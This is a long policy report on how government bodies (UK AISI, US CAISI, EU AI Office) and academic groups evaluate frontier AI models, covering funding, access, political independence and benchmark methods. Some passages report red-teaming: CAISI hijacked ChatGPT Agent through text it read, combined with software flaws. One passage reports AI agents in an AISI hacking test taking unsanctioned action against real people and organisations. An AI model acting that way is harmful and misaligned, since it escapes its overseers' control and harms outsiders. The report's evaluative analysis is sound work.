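A government evaluator does not depend on developers' fees, so it avoids the conflict of interest that undermined the pollution audits in Gujarat. But a legislature sets its budget, politicians choose its leaders, and it usually needs a developer's consent to test a model before release. The three government evaluators that matter most for leading models are the United Kingdom's AISI, the United States' CAISI, and the European Commission's AI Office. The AI Office also enforces the European Union's rules on general-purpose models. The Trump administration renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026.

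### Money and staff

Two press comparisons of the American and British budgets disagree. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reports that CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July, puts CAISI's budget at about $15 million for the year and AISI's at almost six times as much.

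The American figures differ because Transformer counted part of a loan as well as the $10 million that Congress had appropriated. It added $5 million, half of a two-year loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for updates to federal government technology. The British figure depends on the year, because DSIT, the science ministry that then housed AISI, planned to give it £66 million in the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four (DSIT 2025). The table below uses $1.34 to the pound, the rate implied by a conversion in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

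| CAISSI's budget | Ratio if AISI has £60 million | Ratio if AISI has £66 million |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million, without the loan | 8.0 | 8.8 |
| $15 million, with half the loan | 5.4 | 5.9 |

The Associated Press's figure of one-eighth is consistent with £60 million if the loan is excluded, and Transformer's "almost six times" is consistent with £66 million if it is included. The loan covers only two years, so $10 million is the better guide to what the centre can plan on.

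The funding gap between AISI and CAISI will probably widen. DSIT said its £60 million a year was to maintain AISI's current operations, but in October 2026 the British government promised the institute another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If the Treasury spreads that evenly over the three financial years to 2029/30, AISI will have £100 million a year, about 13 times CAISI's $10 million.

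CAISSI's yearly allocation of $10 million can pay for a lot of routine testing. Running nine models on the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost about $40,000, or 0.4% of that amount. New tests can cost far more. A hacking test built on 20 unpublished software flaws would take between 10% and 20% of the allocation at the prices EquiStamp quoted for such flaws. Salaries are probably the largest expense. If an engineer costs the government $250,000 a year with overheads (an assumed figure), 40 engineers would use up the full $10 million, leaving no money for testing.

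AISI reports more than 100 technical staff, and Transformer puts its total staff at more than three times that of CAISI, the American centre. But Transformer also describes CAISI's technical talent as some of the strongest in Washington and mentions its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on aligning OpenAI's models.

AISI also has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, while CAISI has used cloud servers with recent chips. This difference matters more for running a large open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download), training it further, or studying its internal states than for testing closed models, which run on the developers' own servers.

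Members of Congress have tried to give the American centre more money. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan drafted the Great American AI Act, which would authorise $100 million. As of July they had not introduced it, and Transformer reported that it had lost the support of most Democrats over a provision overriding state AI laws. Some lawmakers then tried to include a sum closer to $100 million in a narrower bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, but House rules bar a bill from authorising more than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee. The ceiling for this bill was $20 million, which its text now authorises.

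The House Science Committee approved the narrower bill on June 25 (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). But authorising money only allows Congress to appropriate it later. On November 12 the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still working from a draft of the 2027 spending bill that covers the Commerce Department, and the Associated Press was still reporting $10 million. CAISSI would have a quarter of AISI's planned £60 million if it received $20 million, and more than AISI if it received $100 million, at least before the extra British money.

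### Permission to test

Neither CAISI nor AISI can force a company to hand over a model. Slides that NIST (2026) presented in March describe agreements with three frontier labs. The agreements give CAISI privileged access to models before and after release, and waive the companies' terms of service so that CAISI staff can try to break the models' safeguards. CAISI also chairs a task force that includes the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Department of Energy, both of which can supply classified expertise that AI companies lack.

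In return, CAISI shares its results with the companies confidentially. This can make models safer, because a developer can fix a flaw before attackers learn of it, but the public learns little. In the earlier model, the chance that CAISI reports a flaw (r) may be close to 1 for reports to the developer and close to 0 for reports to anyone else.

Companies benefit from these agreements too. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* presents the company's work with both governments as a way to "build public trust and confidence in advanced AI systems". The public has trouble judging whether that trust is deserved if it cannot see the results, and it cannot easily see the terms of the agreements either. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, and Transformer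 reported that it gave no explanation.

AISI has £60 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, but it cannot test a model it doesn't receive, and its access also depends on goodwill. The institute grew out of a 2023 meeting between then prime minister Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations to have received both Mythos and Fable, two of Anthropic's models, before their release (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Three months later the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

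AISI cannot block a release either. In May 2026 the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds complained that its pre-release analysis had not prevented the chatbot Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualised images, according to Westminster Brief. Her complaint is a better argument for regulation than against AISI's testing, because an evaluator without power over a release can report the weaknesses it finds, but the developer decides what to do about them.

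The EU's AI Office has the strongest legal position of the three. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand information from the developer of a general-purpose model. If the answers are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself, with access through an interface or even to the source code, or appoint outside experts to do so. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these powers.

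It is less clear whether the AI Office has the skill to use them well. In 2025 the Commission said the office had more than 125 staff, but that number included lawyers, economists and policy specialists, and the office promotes European AI as well as policing it. To buy some of the technical capacity the office lacks, the Commission that year invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance on AI safety, covering risks such as biological weapons and hacking. A contractor with the right skills may well have worked for the developers it is asked to examine, or may hope to.

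| | CAISSI | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $10 million a year, plus a temporary loan | £60 million a year planned, plus £120 million promised in October 2026 | Part of the Commission's budget; about €9 million tendered for technical help |
| Staff | Less than a third of AISI's | More than 100 in technical roles | More than 125 in 2025, in all roles |
| Access to closed models | By voluntary agreement | By voluntary agreement | Can demand it by law |
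| Power over developers | None | None | Can impose fines |

AISI has the best record of testing models, but another body has the clearest right to see them. A company that dislikes AISI's findings can stop cooperating.

### What AISI has found

Lambert thought government bodies were well trusted but had little technical capacity. AISI was a few months old when he wrote, and it has since become the best counterexample.

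The evidence comes partly from companies whose models AISI tested. In September 2025 OpenAI described how AISI had attacked the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and credited it with more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Transformer found similar credits in later system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and its tests. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list multiple vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI.

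These credits are good evidence of capacity. The developers knew their models better than AISI and had more time with them, yet AISI found weaknesses they had missed. A company also gains little by inventing faults in its own product, although it gains something by showing that it lets outsiders look for them. But the credits cannot establish AISI's d, because nobody knows how many weaknesses AISI missed.

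CAISI's absence from those cards is weaker evidence, because it shares its findings confidentially and a developer could fix a flaw without mentioning who found it. CAISI has a fraction of AISI's money, but even so it has had at least one notable success. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI said its work with NIST had revealed two novel vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. CAISI's testers combined ordinary software flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent through text it reads, and so got past protections that OpenAI had expected to hold.

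AISI disclosed that during one of its own routine hacking evaluations, AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". So money and expert staff did not guarantee that its test environment would contain the models, just as they had not at OpenAI. The disclosure does count in favour of AISI's honesty, because it was embarrassing and could make companies more reluctant to lend the institute their models.

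Much of AISI's expertise comes from the companies it tests. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, is a technology investor. People who have built leading models know where to look for faults, but they may also have friends, former colleagues or future employers at the companies they test. Excluding them would avoid that conflict of interest, but AISI would lose much of the skill that makes it useful.

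### Who runs the American centre?

The United States had a public dispute over an official's background at an AI company. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director of CAISI. The White House removed him four days later, and Transformer reported that people attributed the decision partly to the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic.

It is reasonable to object to putting Burns, a recent Anthropic employee, in charge of testing Anthropic and its competitors. A rule on past employment, or an agreement that he would stay out of decisions about Anthropic, could have addressed that concern before he started. Removing him as director after four days, during a quarrel with Anthropic, gives his successor reason to think the job depends on more than avoiding conflicts of interest.

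Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, resigned as director of CAISI in July after about three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a Commerce Department official said the appointment was interim from the outset, so the resignation need not be a sign of political pressure. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head. Commerce officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but in November the Associated Press reported that the centre still had none.

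In October another change brought the centre closer to the president's staff. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, who heads its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, by the same account, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre. In November the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former officials, wrote that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Their account was consistent with what a White House official had told The Information.

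These facts show how someone could change a test result, though not that anyone has. A director who can lose the job in four days, or an acting director who also runs the parent agency, is in a poor position to insist on publishing a finding that the White House dislikes.

### The reported halt to publication

The dispute over publishing began in June. An executive order on June 2 directed the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring how well advanced models can hack. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had ordered CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models.

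Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed report on how a model breaks into networks could help attackers, and classified tests can use information that public evaluators aren't allowed to see. But these reasons apply mainly to details of dangerous abilities, and the order reportedly covered CAISI's findings generally. The arrangement also gives the NSA a lot of influence over what the public learns, little more than a decade after the Dual_EC_DRBG affair led NIST's advisers to recommend that NIST be more independent of the NSA.

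Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected in a June 26 letter to Cairncross and Kratsios, asking the administration to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026). Budd supported the NSA's involvement and wanted it to work with CAISI. He argued for publication partly on competitive grounds, because CAISI had used its reports to show the weaknesses of Chinese models and warn American businesses away from them. His letter came before Congress's questions, which the Associated Press dates to August.

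In November the Associated Press wrote that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". NIST's list of publications contradicts this, at least if the statement is meant to cover all the centre's work. After the reported order, the centre published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It then published a joint assessment with AISI of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and an assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which came out in August. The list also includes guidance on handling incidents during training and testing, and a draft on uplift studies that is open for comment until February 2027.

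All three assessments are of Chinese models. The most recent evaluation on the list that focused on an American model dates from before the 2025 renaming, when the centre was still the AI Safety Institute and carried out joint tests with its British counterpart. The centre therefore seems to have stopped publishing evaluations focused on American models well before June 2026. It is unclear from the list whether the order covered only work done under confidential agreements, or whether the administration made an exception for Chinese models or relaxed the order after the complaints.

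Whatever the reason, the centre's r depends on whose model it tests. The US government's assessment of GLM-5.2's safeguards is public, but the public mostly has to learn its view of a new American model's safeguards from comparisons in reports about Chinese models, or from what the developer chooses to disclose.

### Testing DeepSeek V4 Pro

That pattern would matter less if the published assessments were reliable. One of the most detailed covers DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model that CAISI tested in April 2026, before the reported order. Its main finding was that the model trailed the American frontier by about eight months, whereas the developer's own results implied a gap of about two months.

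CAISI downloaded DeepSeek's model and ran it on its own cloud servers, so DeepSeek could not see the questions or adjust the model during the test. CAISI used the settings DeepSeek recommended and reproduced one of its published scores to check the setup. It then compared the model with American models on nine benchmarks in five fields. Results for two of those American models appear below.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
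|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (software, not public) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, not public) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| FrontierScience (science) | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
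| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96% | 94% | 99% |

To combine these scores, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations called item response theory. Each model i has an ability θ<sub>i</sub> and each task j has a difficulty δ<sub>j</sub>. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−(θ<sub>i</sub> − δ<sub>j</sub>)</sup>).

CAISI estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties by finding the values that best fit all the results, giving each of the five fields equal weight. It then converts ability to a points scale on which a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800 points, Claude Opus 4.6 got 999 and GPT-5.5 got 1,260. GPT-5.5's lead of 460 points over DeepSeek's model multiplies the odds by about 14, so it should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving. To express the gap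 in months, CAISI compared DeepSeek's score with the trend in the best American models over time and found it level with GPT-5, released eight months earlier.

CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, which rules out picking them afterward to favor one model. DeepSeek V4 Pro was 5 percentage points behind Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, a software test whose tasks are public, and 16 points behind on PortBench, a private software test that developers could not have trained on. Training on the public tasks or similar ones could explain the difference, but so could the different kinds of programming the two tests cover.

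The eight-month figure combines results that vary widely between benchmarks. DeepSeek's model beat Claude Opus 4.6 on four of the nine, including all three in mathematics, and nearly all of its deficit comes from three others. Two of those are not public, so outsiders can't easily check the scores, and CAISI estimated the model's score on the third from a subset of the tasks. ARC-AGI-2 was the only benchmark in its field, so it carried a fifth of the total weight. Another equally defensible choice of fields could have produced a noticeably smaller or larger gap.

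CAISI's token budgets were small as well. It allowed about 1 million tokens for each task on PortBench and the hacking test, counted by a weighted formula, and half that on SWE-bench Verified. AISI has found that models solve some hacking tasks only with tens of millions of tokens. CAISI gave every model the same limits, which makes the comparison fairer, but the small budgets make the scores lower than the models could achieve. Equal token limits also don't account for price. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks, and users can afford to run a cheaper model for longer.

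A subtler problem is keeping the private tests secret. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the centre ran the Chinese models on its own servers but sent its questions to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services. Questions hidden from a Chinese developer may therefore pass through computers that an American developer, or its business partner, controls. There is no evidence that anyone has exploited this, but over several rounds of testing PortBench is better protected from Chinese developers than from American ones.

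The centre also has an institutional conflict of interest, even though no company pays it. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its duties include assessing the systems of "adversaries", protecting American technology from burdensome foreign regulation and helping to ensure American "dominance" of international standards. A report that Chinese models are weak and insecure serves all of these aims.

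The reports are more even-handed than this might suggest. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of ten tasks that involved building software exploits, and that it answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models did. But CAISI also called it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and reported that none of the public hijacking attacks it tried against the model succeeded. CAISI could have got mathematics scores 5–10% lower by leaving out a special prompt from Z.ai, but it used the prompt.

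AISI's results provide a partial check on CAISI's. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability to be similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was about four months older, and AISI reached the same conclusion using its own narrow hacking tasks. This is the closest thing in AI evaluation to the repeated readings in Gujarat. However, the two institutes are partners who share methods, and CAISI ran at least some of its tests with Inspect, software that AISI built. If their common methods underrate Chinese models, both institutes could make the same error. Still, AISI has no duty to secure American dominance, so its agreement makes deliberate bias in this result less likely.

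CAISI tested Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with some of their safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers can't do, to measure the models' maximum capabilities. On ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws in Chrome's code into working attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57% and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 21%. CAISI published the American scores as a comparison for the Chinese model, but they also show that it has the access and skill to produce useful public findings about the dangerous abilities of American models.

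### The case for closeness to the White House

There is a serious argument that CAISI was too far from power, since independence is of little use to an evaluator if everyone ignores it. In mid-2026 the US government imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, and delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. According to Transformer, CAISI was only peripherally involved in these decisions. It seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the model went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities, but the outcome depended on a contest among advisers, cabinet members and business leaders with access to the president. The White House official who spoke to The Information gave a similar reason for moving the centre's leaders: poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Some observers told the Associated Press that working closer to the president could bring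 the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

Britain offers some support for this view. Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI. When Andy Burnham's new government abolished DSIT in July 2026, it moved AISI into the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*. The promise of £120 million came three months later. But AISI already had far more money than CAISI before the move, and fear of AI had grown in the meantime, so the move may have had little to do with the promise.

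Closeness causes problems in Britain too. In September the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that its request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The government that houses AISI also has dealings with the companies AISI tests. In the same package as the £120 million, the Treasury announced up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for a separate laboratory working on biological threats. Ministers who have just accepted those credits, which could be worth more than three years of AISI's planned budget, might not welcome a damaging report about either company.

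AISI has continued to publish about American models, including its own estimates of how well Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 can hack, so a reader who suspects political interference can at least examine the results. In the United States, by contrast, closer supervision came with a reported order to publish less, and with no reported increase in the centre's budget by November.

The White House is also an unusually bad place for an evaluator of this industry, because the same officials decide which companies face export controls and which models can be released. People would wonder whether the administration's preferences had influenced CAISI if it found a serious flaw in a model from Anthropic, which the administration dislikes, or cleared one from a company the president favoured. Pew's surveys suggest that many would be suspicious, since most supporters of both parties already doubted the government's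 ability to regulate AI.

The AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI and its duties into law, which would make the centre harder for any one administration to close or sideline. It also calls for a study of moving the centre out of NIST. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, War or State, partly because the Commerce Department, which houses NIST, exists to promote economic growth, which may conflict with reporting that a profitable product is unsafe. The Energy Department has supercomputers and national security expertise, but the centre would still answer to the same president in any of these departments.

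Statutory duties would not settle what the centre may publish. NIST's face recognition programme posts every developer's results under the same rules, whichever country the developer comes from. CAISI could already do the same for open-weight models and for public versions of closed ones. To do so for unreleased American models, it would have to renegotiate the agreements that keep its results confidential, and a company that refused could withdraw its model from testing.

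## What can academic groups measure, and with whose resources?

University researchers can publish a damaging result about an American AI model without asking the White House, and most of them have no model to sell. But they have far less money than AISI and rarely see a model before its release. Much of their most useful work is therefore on the tests themselves. They write new benchmarks, find faults in old ones, improve the statistical methods and repeat other people's evaluations.

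Some of this work costs almost nothing. Kenyan researchers criticised HealthBench, OpenAI's medical test, for relying too much on expert opinion, neglecting tropical diseases and assuming Western clinical practice. According to Adan and colleagues, the critics worked from published documents and clinical guidelines without running a model.

### Reliability as well as accuracy

In March 2026, researchers at Princeton University responded to CAISI's draft guidance on automated benchmarks. Their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that evaluators measure how often an agent succeeds but neglect its reliability. The researchers divide reliability into four parts, borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

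- Consistency is whether the agent does the same thing when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is whether it copes with small changes, such as a reworded instruction.
- Predictability is whether it knows when it is likely to fail.
- Safety is how much harm its failures do.

Suppose two agents each solve 70 of 100 tasks in one run. The first would solve the same 70 every time, while the second has a 70% chance of solving each task. One run isn't enough to distinguish them. Over five runs, the number the Princeton group used, the first agent would solve 70 tasks all five times and the second only about 17, because 0.7<sup>5</sup> is about 0.17. A company could avoid giving the first agent the 30 tasks it fails, but it couldn't predict which tasks the second would fail.

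The group used more than 500 benchmark runs of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but reliability improved only slightly. Agents often handled a broken connection well but failed when someone reworded a request without changing its meaning.

The researchers also found grading errors in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, and showed why such errors matter more for some measurements than others. An agent that is 90% confident on each of 100 tasks and solves 90 of them has confidence that exactly matches its success rate. If the answer key rejects ten of its correct answers, its measured accuracy falls moderately, from 90% to 80%, but the agent now appears overconfident by 10 percentage points. After the researchers removed tasks with known errors, predictability scores improved for almost every agent.

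The researchers acknowledge that these results are preliminary and come from a limited set of benchmarks. Producing them also cost money. The median cost of one GAIA run is $140, so 500 runs at that price would cost $70,000. But the main contribution is a measurement method that any evaluator with a larger budget can adopt.

### Four GPUs

Few academic groups have the resources for 500 runs. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs (the chips that run AI models) at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing.

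This limits which models they can study closely. The A100, a GPU common in research, has up to 80 gigabytes of memory, so four hold up to 320 gigabytes. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from 2024, has 671 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). At one byte each, they need at least nine A100s. A researcher with four can examine the internal states of many smaller models, but would have to rent more machines to do the same for the largest open-weight ones. For closed models, the main constraint is the developer's fees.

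Four GPUs are enough for a lot of published research. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that accepted papers on large general-purpose models at eight leading conferences used a median of four. Among 2025 papers on language AI that reported how many GPUs they used, only 11.7% used nine or more, according to *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026).

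These figures probably understate the constraint, because nobody can count the studies that researchers never attempted for lack of machines. Authors also tend to underreport the GPUs they used. Hao and colleagues compared 140 papers with their first authors' survey answers and found that 46% of these authors had used more GPUs than the paper stated, often for experiments left out of the paper.

Research funding also differs greatly between universities. Allen and Taufer report that annual research spending at the 90th percentile of American computing departments recently rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million, while it barely changed at the 25th percentile. In the 2025 financial year, the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American academic computing research, made about 20% fewer new grants, and the share of applications it funded fell from 26% to 19%.

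The main public remedy in the United States is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers computing power, data and models. NSF launched it as a pilot in January 2024, and it supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a centre to run a permanent version. That money pays for coordination, not for research or new machines, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. NSF is also starting a $100 million programme of regional computing hubs, initially ten (Bennet, 2026, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*).

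NAIRR serves all AI research, so evaluators compete with other researchers for its resources. It also depends partly on the industry that evaluators might want to test. GovExec (2026) lists NVIDIA, OpenAI and Microsoft among its private partners. Having a public body between donor and researcher probably reduces the pressure to please the donor, but a company can still decide what to donate and whether to continue.

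Time is also a constraint. In Hao and colleagues' survey, the median project took 123 days and the average 161, and peer review adds to that. GPT-6.2 Astra came out about two months after GPT-6 Astra, so a typical project that began with the first model would still be under way when the second was released. Researchers can post a paper online before review, but that doesn't shorten the experiments. A new method or the discovery of a fault in a benchmark stays useful much longer than a model's score.

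### Terms of service and the risk of a ban

Researchers who can pay for a test may still not have permission to run it. *Testing the Black Box* (Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to find out whether health chatbots give different answers to different people, and whether they start to agree with a patient's mistaken beliefs. The team created simulated patients who differed in location, beliefs and social circumstances, and turned questionnaires about attitudes to subjects such as vaccination into long conversations.

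Terms of service, usage limits and bot detection restricted large-scale testing on the websites patients use. Testing through the API was easier, but it might miss the effects of a chatbot's memory or a user's location. The team could not always reset a session to a known starting point, so it could not tell personalisation from chance. The companies also changed their models without giving traceable version numbers, which made results hard to repeat.

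Some of the difficulties would remain even if a company gave researchers full permission. Simple factual questions got stable answers, which hid the flattery that could emerge over a longer conversation, and accuracy scores could not capture a misleadingly reassuring tone.

*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as they stood in November 2025. All five prohibited abuse of the platform, which often included attempts to get around a model's safeguards, as red-teaming requires. OpenAI required its own review and approval for national security uses, but the researchers found no direct link to a way to request approval. They propose a standard "Research Use" addendum that would permit genuine research with ethical oversight.

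Their study covers the wording of the terms, not how often companies enforce them. Buyers can face similar clauses. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes an AI startup whose licence would have barred a law school from any "test or review" of its product. The startup dropped the restriction after last-minute negotiations, so it may have been boilerplate.

According to VentureBeat, a 2024 paper arguing for legal protection said that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. But at a workshop that October, the lawyer and policy specialist Harley Geiger said that real-life examples of deterred research would greatly help the case for protection, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). That suggests advocates had few well-documented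 cases. The number of bans is a poor guide to how much the threat of a ban deters research, because researchers who avoid a risky project leave little evidence.

In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbour, a promise not to punish people who test AI in good faith. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) supports the idea and compares it with the protection outside cybersecurity testers already have. Geiger pointed out that laws protecting security research do not clearly cover tests for problems such as bias or harmful answers.

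Brundage and colleagues want a safe harbour to cover account suspensions as well as legal liability, because a promise not to sue would do little for a researcher whose account the company then closes. Companies reasonably worry that attackers would pose as researchers, so the protection would apply only to people who disclose flaws responsibly and do not misuse sensitive information. Companies could write these promises into their terms without waiting for legislation.

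In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that organises security testing, published a voluntary framework for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised and not to take legal action over it, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*. Researchers are protected only when they test the systems of a company that has adopted the framework. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that evaluators with a formal agreement can negotiate their own protection. A graduate student with an ordinary account, however, has to accept the standard terms.

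### Control of the test and control of the machines

Many companies offer researchers free credits to use their models, which makes tests cheaper, but a company can refuse to renew them. Adan and colleagues examine this kind of dependence with a framework they call PAAI, for power, access, adequacy and independence. Access means the terms on which an evaluator can use resources and for how long. Adequacy is whether the test is rigorous and suits the place where people will use the model. Independence is whether the evaluator can choose a target, run the test, publish the results and continue the work without anyone's approval.

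Power over an evaluation has two parts, and an evaluator can have one without the other. Design authority is control over what to test and how to score it. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing power, data, funding and model access that the test needs.

The researchers looked for African evaluation projects carried out between November 2022 and December 2025. They found more than 200 candidate sources, assessed 47 in detail and kept 12 projects. Three people coded each project separately, then settled disagreements by discussion. Two of the projects ran no models, and in two others no African researcher helped design the test or analyse the results. The table shows the other eight.

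| Project | Who designed the test | What it ran on | Independence of African evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint multilingual exercise | Mainly Singapore | Singapore's platform | None |
| Joint exercise on agents | Partly Kenya | Singapore's platform (Kenya's tasks) | Minimal |
| Uhura (science and truthfulness) | African researchers | Companies' services, with OpenAI credits | Partial |
| AfroBench (64 languages) | African researchers | Google and OpenAI credits | Partial |
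| IrokoBench (17 languages) | African researchers | Five short-term sources | Partial |
| InkubaLM (a small language model) | African company | Microsoft credits | Partial |
| Sunbird AI (speech recognition) | African organisation | Machines paid for by a foundation | High |
| SAfriSenti (sentiment in tweets) | African universities | Own computers and paid cloud services | High |

Adan and colleagues' central finding is that projects with design authority but no infrastructure authority never had more than partial independence. They admit that this result is partly built into their definitions, but arguably it is entirely built in. They define "partial" independence as control over design and publication with dependence on infrastructure that someone else can withdraw, so a project with only design authority could never have scored higher. The study is more useful as a description of who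 controlled what than as evidence of a regular pattern, which eight cases would be too few to establish anyway.

The two highly independent projects needed little money. Sunbird used about 20 hours of GPU time, and SAfriSenti had no dedicated funding and relied on volunteers to label tweets. But both groups worked with models they could run themselves. Uhura tested closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so its researchers would have depended on those companies even if they had paid full price.

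None of the credit programmes these projects used renews automatically, so a group that finds a serious flaw may have to ask the same company for more credits before it can test the next version. None of the commercial programmes discloses its rules on what researchers may publish.

### Kenya's part in the joint exercises

Adan and colleagues also studied three joint tests by the international network of government AI institutes, to see whether the same division appears outside poor countries. They recorded what each of the ten members did in each test, which gave 29 records because the United States missed the third. In every test, the institutes that led the work also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results.

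Singapore led the multilingual part of the February 2025 exercise. It tested two open-weight models in ten languages on its own platform and wrote the guide for human reviewers. Kenya's staff reviewed the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis for that language. They found that the models sometimes gave partial instructions for doing harm after an apparent disclaimer, but the list of harms came from a framework that others had put into practice.

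Kenya's role grew in July 2025, when the institutes tested agents. Its staff created ten tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, along with the tools the agents would use. They also translated material, reviewed results and helped analyse the hacking tests. France's was the only other institute outside the leaders to contribute new tasks. But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks and supplied the scoring method, and the reports do not mention Kenya running any models.

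This matters because automated scores disagreed with human reviewers 15% to 41% of the time, depending on which model did the grading. In most risk categories, the disagreement was greatest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. If Kenyan reviewers noticed that the automated grader kept missing fraudulent messages in Kiswahili, they would need Singapore to correct the grader and run the test again unless they had their own access.

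National income does not fully explain the division. Canada, a rich country, also has no recorded model runs in any exercise. However, four institutes other than the leaders helped substantially to design the July exercise, and Kenya's was the only one of them that did not run models. The published reports cannot show whether it wanted to run them, and they may leave out some of what it did.

Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to models and computing power, and lead at least one part of the test. This would be cheap for some tests. Gemma 2 27B, one of the two models in the February exercise, has 27 billion parameters and would fit on a single A100 GPU. Kenya would mainly have needed a machine with one A100, the test materials and a written right to reuse them.

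### Academic ties to AI companies

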